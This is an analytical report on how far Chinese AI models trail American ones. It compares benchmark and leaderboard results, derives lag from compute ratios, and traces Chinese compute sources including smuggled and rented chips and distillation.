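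The choice of tests does account for most of the difference. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with two-month-old models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Six of the benchmarks in CAISI's suite are public and cover science, mathematics and ordinary software repair. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of these and came within five percentage points on the other two. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the remaining three benchmarks, which were CAISI's cybersecurity test, its private software test and a partly private set of reasoning puzzles. The first six results alone would suggest that DeepSeek was right. But both models scored above 90 per cent on all three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

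*How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis from the team behind the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found the same pattern. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each score threshold on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. For the period since July 2024, counting only Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results.

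Private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty set-ups at those companies can lower the scores. Faulty hosting doesn't explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

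It is harder to say whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for all years. An old test can't separate today's best models, and a new one may be too hard for 2023 models to score on at all.

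### Leaderboards and everyday use

Chinese models look closest to American ones on measures of everyday usefulness. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index* put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. That percentage is hard to interpret because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model 40 points ahead of a rival rated 1,480 would lead by 2.7 per cent and win about 56 per cent of votes. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two answers to a difficult question is right.

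Artificial Analysis's main product, the Intelligence Index, scores models using tests instead of votes. In April 2026, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60. By October, Chinese models had come closer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of the model's launch, reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

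By 4 December, six weeks later, the same model scored about 46 or 47, and its gap to the leaders had grown from three points to 11 or 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grew even though the model had not become worse. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the index between versions, which is why Raschka used the Progress Index instead, and Anthropic had meanwhile released a stronger model.

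### One model, several gaps

Estimates of how far behind Chinese AI models are can vary greatly for a single model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". A week after its release, British and American government testers found it far behind in hacking.

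| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on web-page code | 1,679 | 1,631 | K3 ahead |
| Intelligence Index | Third place | First and second place | About 1.5 months |
| Progress Index | Level with a model of late April | – | 95 days when the weights came out |
| ECI | 155.5 | 160 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Hardest tier of FrontierMath | About 39% | Close to 90% | Not given in months |
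| ExploitBench (hacking) | 32.2% | 76.2% on average | Not given in months |

The gaps on the Intelligence Index and the ECI are scaling01's calculations, and the ECI score was preliminary. When scaling01 used trend lines instead of neighbouring models, the gaps were 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on the ECI. The voting and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

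Much of the variation comes from how much weight each measure gives to different tasks. By scaling01's count, 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task. Kimi K3 is strong at both. The ECI gives more weight to difficult benchmarks, including research-level mathematics, where K3 is weak. Moonshot's launch results also favoured K3's strengths. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs or judgments, may also have helped more with popular tests than with unusual ones.

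The hacking test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The models had to turn each weakness into a working attack, and the highest level of success was running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best American models did it for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which scored 24.4 per cent according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have seen a gap of this kind.

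Chinese models still trailed in hacking in mid-October, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. That estimate doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a week later.

### Has a Chinese model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Anthropic did not publish a score for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so scaling01 used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate a score of 161, with a 90 per cent interval of 158 to 166.

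In July, scaling01 projected from the trend of the best Chinese models that a Chinese model would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, with a range from late December to mid-June. The forward-looking gap is therefore 11 months, almost twice the backward-looking gap of 6.1 months on the same trend lines. The projected dates were earlier using the individual trends of Moonshot (23 December 2026) and Z.ai (31 December 2026).

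Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Fable 5 had an ECI score of 160, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If the Progress Index and the ECI rank these models in the same order, Moonshot caught up on 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic's launch and two months earlier than Moonshot's trend implied.

This is open to some doubt, because K3 scored lower on the ECI than its Intelligence Index score implied. Before the ECI result came out, scaling01 had used the Intelligence Index score to predict an ECI of 158.3, but K3 scored 155.5. Moonshot had been gaining about 13.8 ECI points a year. At that rate, K3.1 Pro, which came 99 days after K3, would score about 159. That is a little short of 161 but within the uncertainty about Mythos Preview's score. So a Chinese model had probably come close to Mythos Preview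 by December, and may have matched it. Either result would be consistent with scaling01's projection for Moonshot or slightly ahead of it.

### What the measures leave out

All these comparisons start from a model's release date, but developers have their best models before the public does. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would add six weeks to its lead over any Chinese model that matches it. Chinese developers have unreleased models as well, so the correction is the difference between the two delays. According to scaling01, American developers test more thoroughly for safety before release, which could add about a month to the gap. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the relevant scores earlier. If American companies start holding back their strongest models for longer, the gap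 between released models will shrink even if Chinese developers get no closer to them.

Most of the measures also leave out cost, and Chinese models are often cheaper for customers. AISI calculated that one long hacking test would cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4 Pro. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. But the strongest Chinese models are no longer especially cheap. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

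A model can have a low price and still need a lot of compute, because developers choose their own profit margins. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 argues that it needs more reasoning than American models to reach the same answer. If so, a Chinese developer would need more chips to serve the same number of users at the same quality. Two models with equal benchmark scores could then differ greatly in how widely their developers can deploy them.

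Chinese models are also weak on long tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking exercises but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company's network, though it treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 was more dependable than earlier open-weight models. The security company Irregular reported similar findings in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but recorded no verified successes for K3 on its hardest set of problems.

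Small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable American model did so in seven of ten. If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, these results would imply success rates of about 93 per cent per step for K3 and 99 per cent for the American model. A benchmark of single steps would show the two models only about six percentage points apart.

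## How does a shortage of chips become a gap between models?

A developer that is short of chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. The effect on its best model is usually much smaller than the shortage, but the effect on how widely it can deploy that model is closer to the size of the shortage.

Models trained with more compute are generally better. A developer with a tenth of a rival's chips would need two and a half years to match the rival's three-month training run, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished. So developers with fewer chips do smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure it calls speculative. Moonshot used about a sixteenth as many for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. Weaker chips also make large runs harder. RAND's *China's AI Models Are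 Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate.

Experiments take even more compute than the final training runs. Many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Extra research compute probably has diminishing returns. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute would progress about 32 per cent as fast (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

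Serving users has no such diminishing returns. A developer with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies of the same model, which RAND describes as "10x more AI workers". Developers also need this capacity to make training data, which increasingly includes text written by other models and a model's own attempts at tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, including training. A developer short of chips can keep compute for research by turning customers away, but it then has less revenue to pay for chips.

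### From a compute ratio to months

Better algorithms and data let a developer get the same result from less compute. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute for physical compute multiplied by these efficiency gains. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor g every year, and that the follower always has 1/r as much as the leader. T years ago, the leader had 1/g^T of what it has now. The follower has now reached that level if g^T = r, which gives T = ln r / ln g. In months:

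lag = 12 × ln r / ln g

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, estimates g by multiplying three trends. Each year, compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. With g = 10, a follower is about 8 months behind if it has a fifth of the leader's effective compute, 12 months behind with a tenth, and about 17 months behind with a twenty-fifth.

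A large shortage becomes a modest lag because frontier compute grows exponentially. If g is 10, each doubling of the shortage adds the same 3.6 months, whether r rises from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. At that rate, a follower with 96 per cent less compute than the leader is less than a year and a half behind. But a year's lag can mean a large gap in capability, because the frontier now advances in a year by almost twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

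Estimates of g vary widely, mainly because nobody knows how fast software is improving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for software gains of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew 4.1 times a year. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts annual growth at 6.3 times for software and 4.5 times for compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for software, and its *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5 times a year.

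| Basis for g | g | Lag if r = 5 | Lag if r = 10 | Lag if r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 8.6 | 9 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Genewein and colleagues | 10 | 8 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Lifland | 28 | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI | 50 | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |

The uncertainty is greater than even the last row suggests. Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 for software alone, which would put g between 10 and 250. A tenfold shortage would then cause a lag of 12 months at the low end of that range for g and 5 months at the high end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, has a central estimate of 6 for software, with a similarly wide range.

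The formula also implies that if American developers slow down while the compute ratio stays the same, the lag in months gets longer, because the leader passed the follower's current level longer ago. Such a slowdown could come soon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year while the world's stock has only been tripling, so it can't keep up that pace indefinitely. If the growth of training compute fell from 5 to 2.5 times a year, g would fall from 50 to 25, and a tenfold shortage would mean a lag of almost nine months instead of seven.

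### Do followers have equally good algorithms?

The formula can use physical compute only if both sides' algorithms are equally efficient. If the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient, a tenfold shortage of chips becomes a twentyfold shortage of effective compute, and the lag at g = 10 rises from 12 months to almost 16.

Leaders may well have better algorithms, because they can run more experiments and needn't publish the results. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Leaders may also benefit more from the same algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target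 and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute a typical notable model used in 2023, they estimate that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, though the gain for small models could be only about 20-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping a developer once it lacks the compute to use them. If that were true of every developer, a follower would be where the leader was when the leader had the follower's current amount of physical compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 17 months behind, however fast algorithms improved.

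The evidence for such strong dependence on scale is thin. The models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about large models require a long extrapolation. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the recent progress. Developers in both countries already use Transformers, so the finding is relevant to the gap between their models only if newer inventions depend on scale in the same way.

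There is also good evidence that algorithms spread. If they did not, a follower progressing 32 per cent as fast would fall about eight months further behind in algorithms every year. The gap between Chinese and American models has averaged seven months since 2023 and has not grown nearly that fast. *Why America Wins*, an essay by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, lists some of the ways that ideas spread. Researchers change jobs, rivals read each other's papers, and anyone can learn about a model by using it.

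But a shortage of compute still matters when ideas leak. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a follower learns more from the leader when it is far behind and has to rely on its own research as it gets close, so a shortage of compute slows the last part of the catch-up. More compute can also make up for being further behind. In the paper's model, if the leader paused and no ideas leaked, a follower 11.6 months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up about as fast as one 4.9 months behind with a quarter as much.

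### How much compute can one project use?

Individual projects produce models, so r should compare the leading Chinese project with the leading American one. The ratio between the two countries can be very different. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. With g = 10, that ratio would mean a lag of about eight months, but AI Futures Project's scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028.

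This is because compute is less concentrated in the United States, where it is divided among several competing companies and many other uses. The essay forecasts that the leading American project will have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2026 and 2027. In the scenario, China begins to merge its efforts in 2026 and puts 10 of its 15 percentage points of world compute into a single national project. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, which implies a lag of two to four months if g is 10.

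More recent figures support the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. This was roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of that year. A Chinese project with two-thirds of the national total would have had about 1.3 million, close behind OpenAI.

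Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not merged. Each still develops its own models, with far less compute than the leading American companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute. The Chinese government could order a merger, but it would have to take chips away from companies that use them to serve customers, and combine Nvidia and Huawei chips that run different software.

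Meanwhile, American AI compute is becoming concentrated in a few companies without a government order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's total, their joint share will double in two and a half years. If a Chinese developer's compute grew only as fast as the world's total, r would then rise by a third each year, adding about 1.5 months to the lag annually at g = 10.

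The formula also assumes that both sides devote the same share of their compute to research and training, but a Chinese developer could devote a larger share. If it used 80 per cent of its compute this way and the leader used 50 per cent, a tenfold shortage overall would be a 6.25-fold shortage for research and training. The lag at g = 10 would fall from 12 months to between nine and ten.

American companies have more money as well as better access to chips. Stanford put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (Lee, *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*). These figures leave out state funding, so they probably exaggerate the difference. But Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, also reports a large gap between the biggest companies. Alibaba planned to invest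 about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Part of the compute gap therefore comes from a shortage of capital, which would remain even if Chinese factories could make all the chips their customers wanted.

### Can efficiency replace chips?

Whether algorithms can make up for missing chips matters for policy as well as forecasting. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that export controls could meaningfully slow AI development if new algorithms need matching amounts of compute, but would be much less effective if they don't.

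One view is that scarcity forces developers to become efficient. Chan gives three examples. Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek invented a version of attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others, that needs less compute, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot stores the parameters of one model as 4-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) adds that China's open approach, in which most laboratories publish their models for others to build on, helps it innovate near the frontier despite its lack of compute. Scarcity might also encourage risk-taking, because a failed idea wastes less compute when the training run is small.

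Anthropic takes the opposite view in *2028* (2026), calling algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which make all the compute more productive. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and is campaigning for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But researchers without that interest make the same argument, and most of it does not depend on trusting Anthropic.

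In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model, a developer's performance depends on how much it invests in compute and how efficiently it turns that investment into results. When efficiency improves for everyone, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, which they call the access effect, and a given investment buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a new ability requires a certain level of performance. The biggest investor reaches it first, a mid-sized developer reaches it after further gains in efficiency, and eventually an individual can afford it. But by the time the mid-sized developer gets there, the same gains have taken the biggest investor further ahead.

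In the formula, shared gains raise g but leave r unchanged. The follower reaches each milestone sooner after the leader does, but never first. To reduce r, the follower needs gains that the leader can't use. DeepSeek's published methods don't qualify, because American developers can read the same papers. Chan's examples show that Chinese developers are efficient, but not that they are more efficient than their American rivals, who rarely disclose how much compute they use.

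Pilz, Heim and Brown also identify an exception for tasks with a ceiling, where the leader's extra performance stops being useful and followers catch up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps. Some of today's easier benchmarks and many routine uses of AI may have similar ceilings, in which case China's shortage of compute would matter less there than at the frontier.

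The historical record somewhat favours developers with more compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models. It thinks that copying helps both sides, and that only distillation clearly favours the follower, perhaps by a factor of several. It tentatively concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

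China's supply of researchers could also help, though AI Futures Project dismisses this. It models a case in which AI expands the research workforce a thousandfold, with each AI worker as good as the best humans, and finds that progress becomes only 25 times faster. It argues that on this scale, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers". That seems too strong. If every doubling of the workforce had the same proportional effect, then by the model's numbers, quadrupling the number of researchers would nearly double the pace of progress. The true effect of headcount is probably smaller, since part of the modeled speedup comes from the AI workers' unusual skill, but it needn't be negligible.

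Anthropic forecasts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, remote access and distillation. It cites a study in which tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China. If the two countries' leading projects differed by the same ratio, the formula would give a lag of 12.5 months with g = 10, but only about seven months with g = 50. Even at the slower rate, a 24-month lead would require a hundredfold advantage in effective compute. The upper half of Anthropic's range therefore requires American developers to pull far ahead in algorithms as well.

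### The predicted and the observed lag

The formula also works in reverse, so a lag of L months implies that the follower's shortage of effective compute is g^(L/12). The table gives the shortage for lags of three and seven months, the ends of the December range, and for ten months, the longest gap that private benchmarks have suggested.

| Observed lag | Implied shortage if g = 10 | If g = 28 | If g = 50 |
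|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold | 7-fold | 10-fold |
| 10 months | 7-fold | 16-fold | 26-fold |

Chinese developers seem to have at most a tenth as much compute as the American leaders. If g is 50, a tenfold shortage should produce a seven-month lag, so no other explanation is needed. If g is 10, a seven-month lag corresponds to a shortage of less than fourfold, so something else must be making up for the remaining factor of 2.6. If the lag is only three months, something else must be making up for part of the shortage at every growth rate in the table.

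Kimi K2 Thinking allows a more direct test, because both its compute and its capability have been estimated. GPT-5 used sixteen times as much training compute, which by the formula would put Kimi about 14 months behind if g = 10 and eight months behind if g = 50. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed by April, about seven months earlier. This suggests either that the higher growth rate is more accurate or that Kimi had some extra help. But a single pair of models can mislead. DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3, from the American company xAI, came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and had almost the same score, although Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much training compute.

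The remainder could come from distillation, the use of foreign chips, or public benchmarks that overstate what Chinese models can do. Catching up may also be easier than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability, and estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level falls about 60-fold a year. That is much faster than most estimates of software progress. If the follower's own training compute also grew fivefold a year, it would overcome a tenfold shortage in just under five months, which is in the middle of the observed range. However, the estimate relies on a small number of models that needed unusually little compute, and some of them may have been distilled from stronger ones. In that case, it would partly be measuring distillation.

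## How have Chinese developers got round the shortage of chips?

Chinese developers have relied mainly on foreign chips, which they bought legally, obtained through smugglers or rented abroad. They have also made limited compute go further by distilling American models, using published methods and designing models that need less of it. So far, then, a forecast of Chinese chipmaking covers only a minority of the compute available for Chinese models.

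The most detailed breakdown is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter published in April 2026.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

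Even the 32 per cent overstates what Chinese factories contributed, because about 700,000 of the 904,000 chips were Huawei Ascends, most of which contained foreign memory.

ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models would need for training and serving users, and got almost the same figure. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the total's order of magnitude.

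Ownership data leave out much of the compute that Chinese developers can use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, those chips make up just over half of the compute available to Chinese developers.

### Chips bought and smuggled

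Chinese companies bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls, according to ChinaTalk. They bought another 237,000 A800s and H800s in the year before the US government closed the loophole that allowed their sale. Those chips supplied a third of all the compute China has bought legally. The 1.5 million H20s that followed supplied almost half, although each has only about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power. The H20 has fast memory and is good at inference, so its H100-equivalent rating understates how useful it is.

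A much larger legal supply seemed possible in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the January rule on H200s could allow exports of up to a million chips, or about four times as much compute as China could manufacture that year. According to Forkast, American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies in May, but the deals stalled because the Chinese government had not cleared them. A forecaster who considered only American policy would have expected far more H200s to reach China.

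Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted or went missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these chips, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of it. This gave a median of about 530,000.

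As a check, Epoch AI estimated that China's grey-market sellers handle about 700,000 chips. The weakest assumption is the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Trade statistics provide some further support. Epoch AI reported in September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

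Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips may be less useful than legal ones, because Nvidia won't service them and a large cluster needs frequent repairs.

### What DeepSeek spent and which chips it used

DeepSeek benefited from chips bought before the controls began. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. According to CSIS, only four other Chinese companies had that many, and all were big technology firms.

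SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times the $5.6 million quoted for V3's final training run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because servers last for years and do many jobs. If the servers last four years, they cost about $410 million a year, and the V3 run accounts for 1.4 per cent of that.

SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, those 60,000 chips are equivalent to about 28,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* describes the 50,000 newer chips (all but the A100s) as the cluster that trained DeepSeek's R1, but SemiAnalysis was estimating the companies' whole stock.

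CSIS finds it believable that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, because many of V3's techniques compensate for the H800's slow connections to other chips. But that doesn't rule out DeepSeek also having banned chips, such as H100s.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips, keeping Ascends for inference. Patel and colleagues also attribute a delay to the model to the use of Huawei chips, and say DeepSeek was still serving most of its output on Western hardware. DeepSeek's researchers had found that the Ascend 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to McGuire, although its rated processing power is about 77 per cent of the H100's.

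DeepSeek's next flagship model, V4, came out in April 2026, fifteen months after R1. According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascends, and Reuters later reported that the company had made some use of them. Optimising a finished model to run on a chip is much easier than training on it, so DeepSeek's statement doesn't show that Ascends had replaced Nvidia chips in training.

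Other Chinese developers have also trained mainly on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers had used Western hardware for more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024. The first trained wholly on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), that had disclosed training on Ascends among those behind the platform's 4,000 most downloaded models in May 2026. Developers would have good reason to advertise training on Chinese chips and to keep quiet about using smuggled ones.

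There is at least one large exception, the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on a Chinese cluster. Cunningham gives the cluster's claimed size as 50,000 chips and treats the claim as one to be tested. The Mexican university UDLAP, summarising an August report in the South China Morning Post, still described Nvidia hardware as the standard choice for training frontier models.

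### Chips rented abroad

Renting may be the largest source of compute, but it is also the least certain. Until November 2026, American law generally let cloud companies rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. ChinaTalk estimated the total by adding up known and suspected projects, the largest of which was a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and including an allowance for undiscovered ones. That estimate could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

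The time data takes to travel between China and the data centres probably doesn't stop Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training, the chips have to exchange data with one another constantly, but they don't need a fast connection to engineers in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

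Reports about Moonshot also suggest that developers can train models on rented chips. Moonshot rents compute abroad for training, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). The Information found that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, publicly accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

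Bloomberg separately obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers inside China with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Even if they are genuine, 32 servers with the usual eight chips each would be equivalent to only about 600 H100s.

Demand after K3's launch still strained Moonshot's compute so much that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

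### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the research and training behind its answers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns, according to Chan. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3 and had switched between means of access to avoid detection. Moonshot had no comment on Kratsios's accusation in July, and did not immediately respond to Reuters about distillation in November. The American companies compete with Moonshot, but they can see their own usage records, so they are well placed to identify suspicious traffic, though less able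 to judge how much it improved a Chinese model.

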